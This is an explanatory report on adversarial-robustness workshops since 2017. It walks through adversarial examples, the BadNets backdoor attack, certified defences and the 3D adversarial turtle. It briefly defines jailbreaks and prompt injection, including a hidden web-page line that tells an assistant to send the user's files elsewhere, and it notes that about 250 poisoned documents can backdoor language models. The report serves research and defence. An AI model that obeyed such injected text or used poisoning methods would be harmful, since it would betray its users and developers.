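# Adversarial robustness workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR since 2017

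## What a conference workshop is, and what was known about attacks on machine learning by 2017

Adversarial robustness is the study of whether a machine-learning system still gives correct answers when somebody tries to make it fail. Since 2017 researchers have discussed it at workshops, one-day meetings attached to the three largest machine-learning conferences: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). NeurIPS was abbreviated NIPS until 2018, and this report uses the older name for meetings held under it. The field grew fast over this period. NeurIPS (2025) counted 8,008 registrants for its 2017 meeting and about 26,400 for 2025.

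### How a workshop differs from the main track

A conference's main track consists of its own peer-reviewed papers, which authors submit in finished form. Under the NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook, the main text can be at most nine pages, reviewers are not told who wrote the paper, and authors may respond to the reviews before the area chairs and senior area chairs decide. In 2025 NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions. Accepted papers go into the proceedings.

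To run a workshop, a team first writes a short proposal. According to *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026), the proposal must cover the topic, the schedule and the invited speakers in up to three pages, noting which speakers have agreed, and the organisers in up to two more. There may be no more than eight organisers. A team that has run the workshop before must also report how many papers it received and how many people came. The chairs hope for "an informal, dynamic venue for discussion of work in progress".

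The NeurIPS 2023 selection is a fair example of how workshops are chosen. Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues, that year's workshop chairs, accepted 58 of 167 proposals, or 35% (*Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops*, 2023). They recruited 127 reviewers and got at least three reviews for every proposal. Besides the reviews, they considered the balance between theory and applications and between research areas, so a proposal in a crowded area, such as language models that year, was less likely to be accepted. Proposers received a short summary of the decision but not the reviews. One of the accepted workshops, *Backdoors in Deep Learning*, was wholly about one kind of attack.

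Workshop places have since become scarcer relative to demand. NeurIPS accepted 56 of 204 proposals in 2024, according to *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* (Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024). The 2025 meeting had 63 workshops, 55 in San Diego and eight in Mexico City. For December 2026, NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals, to be held across Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. That is 22%, compared with 25% of papers in the main track in 2025. ICML's acceptance rate was lower still. It received 247 proposals in 2026, up from about 150 the year before, and had room for 44, according to *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026). ICLR accepted 20 of 103 proposals in 2024, then expanded to two days of workshops and accepted 40 of 122 in 2025, according to *Workshops at ICLR 2025* (Sui, Alquier and colleagues). It accepted 40 again in 2026, from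 135 valid proposals (ICLR, 2026). ICLR tells proposers that the number of workshops it can accept depends on how many rooms the venue has.

A year without a workshop on attacks is therefore weak evidence that interest had faded. Neu and Paquette chose the ICML workshops themselves, without outside reviewers. They narrowed the proposals to about 70 that they thought would all have made great workshops, then made the final cut partly on personal taste. They also had to decide, case by case, whether to give a subject to a team that had run a workshop on it before or to a new group. At NeurIPS, being part of a series neither helps nor hurts a proposal, but Lin and colleagues list relying on past success among the common faults they saw. A team that wants a second year has some reason to change its title and pitch, which makes a series harder to follow from titles alone.

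After a conference accepts a workshop, the organisers issue their own call for papers and find their own reviewers. Zamzmi and colleagues advise recruiting enough reviewers to give each paper three reviews, with nobody reviewing more than three papers. The timetable is short, with a suggested submission date of 29 August and decisions required by 29 September. They don't ask for author responses or for area chairs above the reviewers. They also bar organisers from giving talks at their own workshop or submitting papers to it. This matters when counting the people involved, because nobody can be both an organiser and an invited speaker at the same workshop.

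All NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival, meaning that they appear in no proceedings and their authors may still publish the same work elsewhere. NeurIPS expressly permits this in its main-track handbook, and asks reviewers who recognise a submission from a workshop not to mention it, to protect the authors' anonymity. One ICML 2026 workshop invited papers that were under review at NeurIPS at the time (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026), though rules on already published work differ between workshops. Non-archival workshops can be hard to research later because organisers decide whether to put the accepted papers online. The main record of a workshop is often its website, and many of these websites survive only in part.

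### The kinds of attack

Researchers who study an attack start from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A defence against an attacker who can alter one photograph on its way to a classifier may do nothing to stop an attacker who can slip files into the training data.

The best-known attack is the adversarial example, an input altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Write x for the original input, y for its correct label, f for the model and L for the loss, the number that training pushes down and that is large when the model's answer is bad. The attacker looks for the change d that solves this problem:

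maximise L(f(x + d), y) over all d with ‖d‖ₚ ≤ ε

The norm ‖d‖ₚ measures the size of the change. For an input of n numbers, it is (|d₁|ᵖ + … + |dₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p). With p = 2 this is straight-line distance, and as p goes to infinity it becomes the largest change to any single number. An attacker altering an image is usually limited to the Lp ball, the set of inputs within distance ε of x. This limit is meant to keep the change small enough that the image looks the same to a person and y is still the right answer.

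A classifier with three inputs can illustrate this. It computes a score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ and answers "stop sign" when s is positive and "something else" when s is negative. For a three-pixel image of a stop sign with brightness (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), the score is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the classifier answers correctly. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1, so that p is infinite and ε = 0.1. The score falls most when each pixel moves by 0.1 against the sign of its weight, which gives d = (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1). The image becomes (0.4, 0.3, 0.0) and the score becomes 0.8 − 0.9 + 0 = −0.1, so the classifier answers "something else". If L is the common logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−s)), it rises from 0.47 to 0.74, the highest value possible within the limit.

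The score moved by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. That sum grows with the number of pixels. With 10,000 pixels and weights of size 2, a change of 0.001 per pixel, which nobody would notice, moves the score by 20. For any ε below 0.5/6, or about 0.083, no allowed change can flip the answer on the three-pixel image. A defence that comes with a proof of this sort for a given input is a certified defence. The result also depends on the norm. If the attacker must keep to an L2 distance of 0.1, the score can shift by at most 0.1 × √14, or about 0.37, which is too little to change the stop sign's classification.

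Deep networks have no such simple solution. Attackers follow the gradient of the loss for several steps, but the damage they find is only a lower bound on the worst possible damage, so a network that withstands one search may fail against a better one.

By the spring of 2017 researchers had extended the method well beyond single digital images. Krakovna (2017), in *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, described attacks that still worked after the altered image had been printed and photographed. Others disrupted image segmentation, in which a model labels each region of a scene, and she noted that this could affect a self-driving car's ability to recognise pedestrians. Still others sabotaged policies trained by reinforcement learning while they were in use. More reassuringly, an adversarial example made for one model may fool another, but usually not into the same error. If the first model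 labelled a school bus as a crocodile, the probability that the second would give that same wrong label was at most 4%. Researchers overcame this by building the example against several models at once, though this seemed to work well only if one of them had an architecture similar to the target's.

Some of the defences presented tried to detect adversarial inputs, either with an extra subnetwork or by looking for unusual variance in the minor statistical components of an image. The others used adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples. Researchers had now scaled this up to larger models and data sets, and found that models of higher capacity resisted attacks better. Krakovna judged that attacks were ahead and that defence was starting to catch up. The evidence for the second claim was weaker. For example, the detector subnetwork generalised to new attackers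 only if they were similar to, or weaker than, the attacker used in training, and a real attacker has no reason to be either.

Adversarial examples are used to attack a model after it has been trained. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data to damage or steer the trained model, for instance by feeding mislabelled messages to a spam filter that learns from its users. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as the sticker on a road sign in the 2017 paper BadNets. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor.

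Two more attacks emerged with language models, after the first workshops. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that overrides the instructions of the person or developer using it. For example, a line hidden in a web page might direct an assistant to send its user's files elsewhere. The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection. NeurIPS now forbids authors from using prompt injections to manipulate the review of their papers.

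### The position in early 2017

Two groups of researchers were working on these attacks, and they mostly published in different places. Machine-learning researchers used their own conferences, such as ICLR, where Christian Szegedy and colleagues presented the paper that named adversarial examples in 2014. Security researchers went to meetings such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner presented an influential set of attacks on image classifiers in May 2017. The two fields also ran their workshops differently. In 2016 David Evans, a security researcher at the University of Virginia, helped to organise a NIPS workshop on learning from data held by several owners who do not want to pool it. The announcement, *Private Multi‑Party Machine Learning* (University of Virginia Security Research Group, 2016), said that NIPS workshops differed from the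 usual ones at security conferences and had "lots of invited talks", with short papers as an additional way to take part. When a programme relies on invited talks, its content depends a good deal on which of the two groups the organisers know. Evans and his colleagues invited Dawn Song, a security researcher at Berkeley, who spoke on *Lessons and Open Challenges in Secure and Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Song, 2016).

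Attacks that aim at a wrong answer got more room in a workshop series called *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*. In *CfP*, a call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) announced an edition at ICML in New York in June 2016, and the workshop met again at NIPS in Barcelona that December. Steinhardt's September call for the Barcelona workshop had five headings, the first of which included adversarial inputs and corrupted training data. The others covered matters such as how a system can notice its own limits or learn what its users value. Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, gave an invited talk, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (Goodfellow, 2016). The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, a co-sponsor, counted 29 papers and classed them as AI safety. Security was one of several invited fields, and the workshop clashed with the one on private learning. NeurIPS's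 *NIPS 2016 Workshop Book* (2016) lists both on 9 December, in different rooms. The programme of ICML (2017) has the same clash, with *Private and Secure Machine Learning* and a further edition of the reliability workshop both on 11 August in Sydney.

### The workshops from 2017 to 2026

Organisers of later workshops listed earlier ones, but the lists are incomplete. The BANDS workshop at ICLR 2023 listed eight related meetings, and the TSRML workshop at NeurIPS 2022 listed eleven. Both lists omit the 2018 NeurIPS workshop and the 2021 ICML workshop that appear in the table, and both include meetings at computer vision conferences, which the table leaves out. The 2026 NeurIPS workshops are due to meet between 11 and 13 December.

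| Year | Conference | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | NIPS | Machine Learning and Computer Security |
| 2018 | NeurIPS | Security in Machine Learning |
| 2019 | ICML | Security and Privacy of Machine Learning |
| 2020 | ICLR | Towards Trustworthy ML: Rethinking Security and Privacy for ML |
| 2021 | ICLR | Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems |
| 2021 | ICML | A Blessing in Disguise: The Prospects and Perils of Adversarial Machine Learning |
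| 2022 | ICML | New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning |
| 2022 | NeurIPS | Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning (TSRML) |
| 2023 | ICLR | Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning (BANDS) |
| 2023 | ICML | New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning, second edition |
| 2023 | NeurIPS | Backdoors in Deep Learning: The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly |
| 2024 | ICLR | Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models |
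| 2024 | NeurIPS | New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning, third edition |
| 2024 | NeurIPS | Red Teaming GenAI: What Can We Learn from Adversaries? |
| 2025 | ICLR | Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications |
| 2026 | ICML | Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond, second edition |
| 2026 | NeurIPS | Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond, third edition |
| 2026 | NeurIPS | Foundations of Language Model Security: Theory, Practice and Fundamental Limits |

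## NIPS 2017: Machine Learning and Computer Security

The workshop *Machine Learning and Computer Security* met in Long Beach, California, on Friday 8 December 2017. Jacob Steinhardt, who had called for papers for *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* the year before, organised it with Nicolas Papernot, Bo Li, Chang Liu, Percy Liang and Dawn Song. In their announcement on the NeurIPS website, they wrote that traditional computer security relies on well-defined attack models and proofs, but that a science of security for learning systems "has proven more elusive". They saw several obstacles: attackers can target a learning system in very different ways, its weaknesses are hard to locate because its data are hard to trace to their source, and clear formal definitions of security suited to such systems were lacking. Meanwhile, companies were already using machine learning to detect intrusions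 and malware, and in valuable software such as programs that predict stock prices from market sentiment.

Some of the same people had met that September in Palo Alto, at a workshop on adversarial learning supported by the US Army Research Office. McDaniel, Boneh and colleagues (2017) opened the workshop with slides titled *Welcome*. The hosts included Song and Kamalika Chaudhuri, who later spoke in Long Beach.

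### The programme

The organisers' *Call for Papers* asked for work on any aspect of machine learning related to computer security. Its examples included case studies of spam detection, data poisoning, adversarial examples, model theft and white papers on formal threat models. Authors had to explain how their work related to security, for instance by describing an attack model. Papers with new results could be at most four pages long, excluding references and appendices. A separate "encore track" accepted previously published papers of any length. The second and last deadline was 6 November, about a month before the meeting. The organisers promised a best paper award of $1,000, and later named a best attack paper and a best defence paper.

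The workshop's online programme lists seven invited talks, most of them half an hour long, four 15-minute contributed talks and one demonstration. The first of four sessions, "Secure Machine Learning in Practice", covered machine learning as a tool for defenders. Alan Qi described its uses in security at Ant Financial, a Chinese payments company. Mayana Pereira and colleagues presented a way to spot domain names that malware generates. An infected computer may try thousands of these names until it reaches one that the attacker has registered, and some malware builds them from dictionary words to make them look less random. Pereira's group used a graph of words to recover the dictionary. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues then spoke on detecting intrusions in cloud computing.

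The session on machine learning, cybersecurity and society paired a talk by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, *International Security and the AI Revolution*, with the prize-winning attack paper. The session after lunch covered the vulnerabilities of learning systems, with Ian Goodfellow on defences, the prize-winning defence paper, Donald Brinkman on the games people play with bots, and the demonstration. The last session covered formal definitions and verification. Chaudhuri spoke on protecting privacy when the records in a data set are correlated, and Ludwig Schmidt on training models to withstand adversarial examples. Clark Barrett (2017), who works on constraint solving and its use in checking systems, presented *Towards Verification of Deep Neural Networks*.

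The organisers wanted to bring security and machine-learning researchers together, and the programme did that. It's less clear how much each group could use the other's research. Most work on adversarial examples assumed an attacker who must stay inside an Lp ball around a real image. Someone registering domain names for malware can choose any available name, so a limit on the distance from an original means very little in that case.

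### BadNets: a backdoor from the supplier

Training a large network took weeks on many processors in 2017. Many users therefore paid a cloud company to do it, or started from a model that somebody else had trained. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the best attack paper, asked what a dishonest supplier could do with that position. (The figures below come from their revision of 2019.)

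In their threat model, the user sends the supplier a training set and a description of the network, such as the number and size of its layers. The supplier returns the trained weights. The user then tests the network on examples the supplier has never seen and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. The supplier may do anything during training, even set the weights by hand. But the architecture is fixed, so the supplier cannot attach a second network to detect the trigger, and the same weights must both perform the user's task and recognise the trigger.

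Gu and colleagues showed that poisoning the training data was enough to plant a backdoor in a network. They started with MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and an ordinary network that classified 99.5% of them correctly. Their trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where the original images are always dark. They added copies of randomly chosen training images to the training set, each with the bright pixel and the label they wanted, and trained the network on the combined set.

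In one version, the network was trained to answer with the next digit whenever an image contained the trigger, so that a 3 became a 4. Its average error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of a network trained without the attack, so a test on clean data would not have revealed the attack. It gave the attackers' answer on all but 0.56% of images with the trigger. The attackers also tried all 90 ways of turning one particular digit into another, and the error on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points. The attack still worked when images with the trigger made up only 10% of the training set. A larger share made the trigger more reliable but the network slightly less accurate on clean images. Ten per cent would be a lot for an outsider to slip into somebody's data, but a supplier who controls the whole training run could easily add that much.

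The second experiment used a detector that finds and classifies US road signs in photographs taken from a car. Gu and colleagues trained it on 8,612 images, some of which they altered by pasting a trigger about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign. They tried a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. They wanted the detector to classify a stop sign with the trigger as a speed-limit sign.

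| Network | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues call the average accuracy comparable to the honest network's, which is fair for the square and the flower. But all three networks were worse at recognising ordinary speed-limit signs, by 3.6 to 12 percentage points, so a user with an honest network for comparison might have noticed a problem by checking each class separately. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. They tested only one photograph of one sign, which shows that the attack can work outside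 a computer but not how often it does.

Their hardest test was whether the backdoor would survive retraining. A user might download the backdoored US network and adapt it to Swedish signs, usually by keeping the early layers, which detect shapes and edges, and retraining only the last few on new data, in this case clean Swedish images. After this retraining, the backdoored network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, compared with 72.7% for a network retrained the same way but without a backdoor. With the trigger present, the backdoored network's accuracy fell to 61.6%. Part of that drop occurred because the trigger is a sticker that covers some of the sign, and the accuracy of the network without a backdoor also fell, to 70.2%. The backdoor itself therefore accounts for about nine points, a much weaker effect than before retraining.

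Gu and colleagues strengthened the backdoor using three groups of neurons in the last of the early layers, which they had noticed became active only when the trigger was present. Multiplying the weights into those neurons by 20 before releasing the US network cut the Swedish network's accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%. This is 25 points below the honest network's accuracy and is the source of the 25% in their abstract. Accuracy on clean signs fell to 68.3%. They reported this drop as 3%, but it was 4.4 points relative to the honest network.

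BadNets distinguishes its attack from adversarial examples, which it describes as "bugs in non-malicious models". The paper expects backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solves adversarial examples, because treating some inputs specially is part of what networks are meant to do. Nothing since has contradicted this, and later research on backdoors, the subject of two workshops in 2023, has shown that an attacker needs far less control than the paper assumed. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although that backdoor only made the models produce gibberish.

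### A proof for small changes

The best defence paper was about adversarial examples for deep networks. Their hidden layers usually consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If every unit is known to be on or off, the network is linear and the worst case is easy to find. But an attacker can change which units are on, so an exact proof must cover every combination the attacker could bring about, and 30 units that could be either on or off give more than a billion combinations. Barrett's group was working on exact proofs, using solvers that rule out many combinations at once. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that networks are too opaque for engineers to check by hand.

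Kolter and Wong (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, gave up exactness to get speed. Suppose the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε. Their method first works out, for every unit, a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the input z that the unit could receive. If l is at least zero, the unit is always on and its output equals z. If u is at most zero, it is always off and its output is zero. These cases need no approximation. When l is negative and u is positive, the unit could be in either state, and Kolter and Wong replace the exact rule for its output h with three inequalities:

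h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of h against z, the exact rule is a bent line, and the inequalities describe the triangle above it, with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). For example, if a unit's input can range from −1 to 3, the true output at an input of 0 is 0, but the inequalities allow anything up to 3 × 1/4 = 0.75.

The conditions are now all linear, so together they describe a convex region, the "outer polytope" of the title. It contains everything an attacker could make the network compute, and some things no attacker could. For each wrong class, the method then looks for the point in this region where the right class's score minus the wrong class's score is smallest. If this difference is positive for every wrong class, no allowed change can alter the answer, and the image has a certificate. If it is negative for some class, there may be a real attack, but the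 method cannot tell whether an attacker could reach that point.

Finding that point means solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, but doing so for each image and each wrong class would be far too slow for training. Kolter and Wong instead used the program's dual, a companion problem that every linear program has. Any permitted solution of the dual gives a valid bound on the original, though not necessarily the best one. Here the dual has almost the same structure as the backward pass that computes gradients in ordinary training, so one such pass gives a guaranteed bound without solving the linear program.

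This also made it possible to train on the bound. Kolter and Wong reduced an upper limit on the loss that any allowed change to the training images could cause, rather than the loss on the unchanged images. This step is essential because, in a network trained in the usual way, the slack from the triangles builds up from layer to layer until the bound is useless. Training on the bound leads to weights that keep it reasonably tight.

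On MNIST, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, they trained a small convolutional network with a certified error of 8.4%, meaning that on at least 91.6% of the test images the network is correct and no change within the limit can alter its answer. The true error under the worst attack may be lower, because some images without a certificate may still be safe. The guarantee covers every attack within the limit, including ones not yet invented, whereas adversarial training protects only against attacks similar to those used in training.

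Nobody knows the correct label when a network is in use, but Kolter and Wong can still guarantee that their method detects every adversarial example. If an attacker changes the network's answer by moving an image by at most ε, the original image lies within ε of the altered one and gets a different answer, so the altered image cannot have a certificate. A system that flags every input without a certificate will therefore catch it, along with some harmless inputs.

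The main limitation was network size. The bounds l and u need extra computation for every hidden unit, and the total computation grew roughly with the square of the number of units, which ruled out networks for ordinary photographs. Goodfellow had shown a slide that read "Please quit caring about MNIST" in the talk just before.

In that talk, *Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow (2017) presented defences that worked on harder images but came without proofs. One was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of zeros and ones that fills up as the pixel gets brighter, so a tiny change usually alters one digit or none. It performed much better against direct attacks on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The other defence, ensemble adversarial training, trains a model on adversarial examples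 made for several other models. Goodfellow called it the best defence so far on ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs, and said that the top ten entries in one round of a defence competition had all used it at least in part.

Kolter and Wong lowered their certified error on MNIST to 5.8% by June 2018. Later tools start with the triangle, then split the undecided units into cases until they complete the proof or find a real attack. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the neural-network verification competition every year from 2021 to 2024.

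### The turtle that a classifier took for a rifle

In 2017, adversarial examples that fooled a classifier on a computer often stopped working once somebody printed them and photographed them from a slightly different angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, cite two papers with this finding and set out to overcome the problem. They demonstrated the result in Long Beach.

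Their method is called expectation over transformation. Let x be the original, x′ the altered version, and t a transformation such as a rotation, a change of lighting or the noise of a camera. The attacker chooses a distribution T of transformations that the object is likely to undergo and then solves this problem:

maximise the average over t in T of log P(target | t(x′)), while the average distance between t(x′) and t(x) stays below ε

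Here P(target | t(x′)) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen wrong answer. In practice the researchers draw a few transformations at random, average the gradients, take a small step, and repeat. They also replace the fixed limit with a penalty on changes in colour, measured on a scale that roughly matches human perception.

The three-pixel stop sign from the previous section shows why averaging helps. The classifier computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ and outputs "stop sign" if the result is positive. Suppose the camera may shift the picture by one pixel, wrapping round at the edge, so that the classifier receives (x₂, x₃, x₁) instead. For the image (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), the score is 0.5 unshifted and 0.6 shifted. The earlier attack, (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), lowers the unshifted score to −0.1 but raises the shifted score to 1.0, so it fails if the camera moves slightly. An attacker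 who minimises the average of the two scores raises the third pixel instead of lowering it. With changes of 0.35 per pixel, the scores become −0.9 and −0.1, and the attack works in both positions. It needs a larger change than the earlier attack because, with this pattern, the shifted picture is still classified correctly when the change is below 0.3 per pixel.

With a solid object, the attacker controls only the surface pattern, and the person taking the picture controls the rest. Athalye and colleagues used ordinary 3D graphics software to work out, for each pose, where each point of the pattern appears in the picture. Rendering the object in that pose is then a matrix multiplication, so they could compute the classifier's gradient with respect to the pattern. For objects they meant to print, they also simulated variations in lighting, camera noise and the printer's considerable colour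 errors.

They attacked Inception v3, a widely used ImageNet classifier, and picked the target classes at random. They first altered 1,000 2D images and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier predicted the target class 96.4% of the time. They then tested five simulated 3D objects, with 20 targets each, in 100 random poses. The average success rate was 84.0%, though a few objects had much lower rates than the rest.

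Finally, they printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, and photographed each 100 times from many angles. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was correct in two. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, gave another wrong label in 31 and was correct in ten. The other wrong labels were often close to the target. After "rifle", the most common labels for the turtle were "revolver" and "holster". The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly in every photograph.

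This is strong evidence that a change of viewpoint does not protect a classifier, though one caption overstates the result by saying that the turtle is classified as a rifle "at every viewpoint". It is weaker evidence for the broader claim that adversarial examples threaten systems in use, because the team printed two objects and attacked one classifier, whose inner workings they knew completely. They also give no guarantee for conditions outside the distribution they chose. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, calls the turtle "perhaps" the first case of an adversarial pattern on a complex 3D shape that worked from different angles in the real world.

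Expectation over transformation can also be used against defences that randomly alter each input to disrupt attacks, because an attacker can include that randomness in T. In February 2018, less than two months after the workshop, Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used the method and related techniques to break several published defences, including the thermometer encoding that Goodfellow had presented in Long Beach. Researchers have routinely tested randomised defences against the method since then.

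### What the two prizes rewarded

The two winning papers dealt with systems of very different scale. Gu and colleagues attacked a full-size road-sign detector in a commercial arrangement that already existed, while Kolter and Wong protected a small network that read digits. Two prizes chosen by a few people from one autumn's submissions are weak evidence about the field, though they fit Krakovna's view from the spring that defence was behind but catching up. The winning defence could handle only small systems, but it came with a proof, unlike the detectors she had described.

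The winning defence would not have stopped the winning attack either. Kolter and Wong's certificate covers changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, whereas the trigger in the digit experiment turns a dark pixel bright, a change of nearly 1. A backdoored network could have valid certificates for clean digits and still respond to its trigger. The guarantee does not cover the turtle either, because turning an object by a few degrees can change many pixels by more than 0.1. Each of the three papers had a clear threat model, but all three were different, which is close to what the organisers had complained about in their announcement.

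## NeurIPS 2018 and ICML 2019: provable defences, poisoned data and the law

The next two workshops, in Montreal on 7 December 2018 and in Long Beach on 14 June 2019, returned to the 2017 organisers' complaint that nobody had a clear formal account of security for learning systems. Papernot and Steinhardt organised the Montreal workshop too, this time with Florian Tramèr, Kamalika Chaudhuri and Matt Fredrikson. Their announcement, NeurIPS's *Workshop on Security in Machine Learning*, gave three reasons why researchers still understood the weaknesses of these systems poorly. Designers of learning algorithms had assumed benign conditions, in which new data come from the same source as the training data, and this left attackers many openings. There were few theoretical tools for analysing how models generalise, and models gave no reliable estimate of their own confidence. The organisers added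 that most research had covered "a small set of application domains and threat models".

The NeurIPS workshop book lists ten talks. The morning began with three on guarantees. Jerry Li spoke on Sever, a method for training when some of the data are corrupt. Aditi Raghunathan followed with semidefinite certificates, and the third talk covered interval bounds. The morning ended with danah boyd's talk, "A Sociotechnical Approach to Security in Machine Learning", and a paper on the law. In the afternoon, Been Kim discussed using interpretability to decide when not to use machine learning, Somesh Jha spoke on semantic adversarial examples, which alter meaningful features of an input, and Marta Kwiatkowska spoke on proving that networks are safe. The other two talks were on finding rare catastrophic failures in trained agents and on poisoning federated learning.

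### Certificates from semidefinite programs and from intervals

Kolter and Wong's convex outer polytope, the winning defence of 2017, gave useful guarantees mainly for networks trained with it. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, wanted certificates for networks that somebody else had trained with other aims. They started from an exact description of a ReLU unit. If its input is z, its output h is the only number that satisfies

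h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h(h − z) = 0

The last condition contains products of variables, which makes the worst case hard to find. Raghunathan and colleagues put the products of every pair of variables into a matrix and treated its entries as unknowns. They required only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, as every such matrix of products is, and dropped the requirement that it come from one real set of values. This turns the search into a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can handle. Because the matrix includes products of different units, the bound takes some account of how units vary together, whereas the triangles in Kolter and Wong's method treat each unit separately. The new bound was tighter than earlier ones and gave meaningful guarantees on three "foreign" networks. But semidefinite programs are slow to solve, and the number of entries in the matrix grows with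 the square of the number of units.

In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) chose a bound that is looser but takes far less computation. One of their examples shows why a proof is worth having. A small network still recognised a handwritten eight after an attack with 200 gradient steps from each of ten starting points, but an exhaustive search found a change within the same limit, 0.1 per pixel, that made the network classify it as a two.

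Interval bound propagation carries a range of possible values through the network, layer by layer. Write the range of the inputs to a layer as a centre m and a radius r, so that each input lies between m − r and m + r. If the layer computes Wx + b, then

output centre = Wm + b, output radius = |W|r

where |W| is the matrix W with all its minus signs removed, since only the sizes of the weights count, as in the stop-sign example. A ReLU unit never turns a larger input into a smaller output, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends of the range.

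Take an image of two pixels, (0.6, 0.4), and an attacker who can change each by 0.1. Then m = (0.6, 0.4) and r = (0.1, 0.1). Suppose the first layer has two neurons:

z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂

z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.9

The intervals for z₁ and z₂ have centres 0.8 and 0.1, and radii 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3 and 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. So z₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.1, and z₂ between −0.1 and 0.3. After the ReLU units, h₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.1, and h₂ between 0 and 0.3.

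If the network scores the right class as h₁ + h₂ and the wrong class as 2h₂, the right score is at least 0.5 and the wrong one at most 0.6, so comparing these bounds gives no certificate. But the margin between the two scores is h₁ + h₂ − 2h₂ = h₁ − h₂, which is at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The margin is therefore always positive, and the image has a certificate. Gowal and colleagues always merge the last layer with the margin in this way.

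The true smallest margin is 0.4, which occurs when both pixels are 0.5. Interval bounds underestimate it because they combine the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, and no single image produces both. h₁ reaches its minimum of 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5), while h₂ reaches its maximum of 0.3 at (0.7, 0.5). Kolter and Wong's triangles give a bound of 0.35 for the same network.

Like the triangles, intervals loosen from layer to layer, so Gowal and colleagues also trained on the bound. Their loss is

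κ × (loss on the clean image) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case scores)

where the worst-case scores give the right class its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. Training on this loss from the start was unstable. They began with κ = 1 and an attacker who could change nothing, then slowly lowered κ to ½ and raised the limit ε to its target. In tests with parts of the method removed, the gradual rise in ε turned out to be necessary.

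Computing the bound takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. On the smallest network, one pass through the MNIST training images took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 with intervals, 8.5 with adversarial training and two minutes with a later, faster version of Kolter and Wong's method. This let the group train a network with 230,000 hidden units, while the older method could handle nothing larger than their medium network, which had 47,000.

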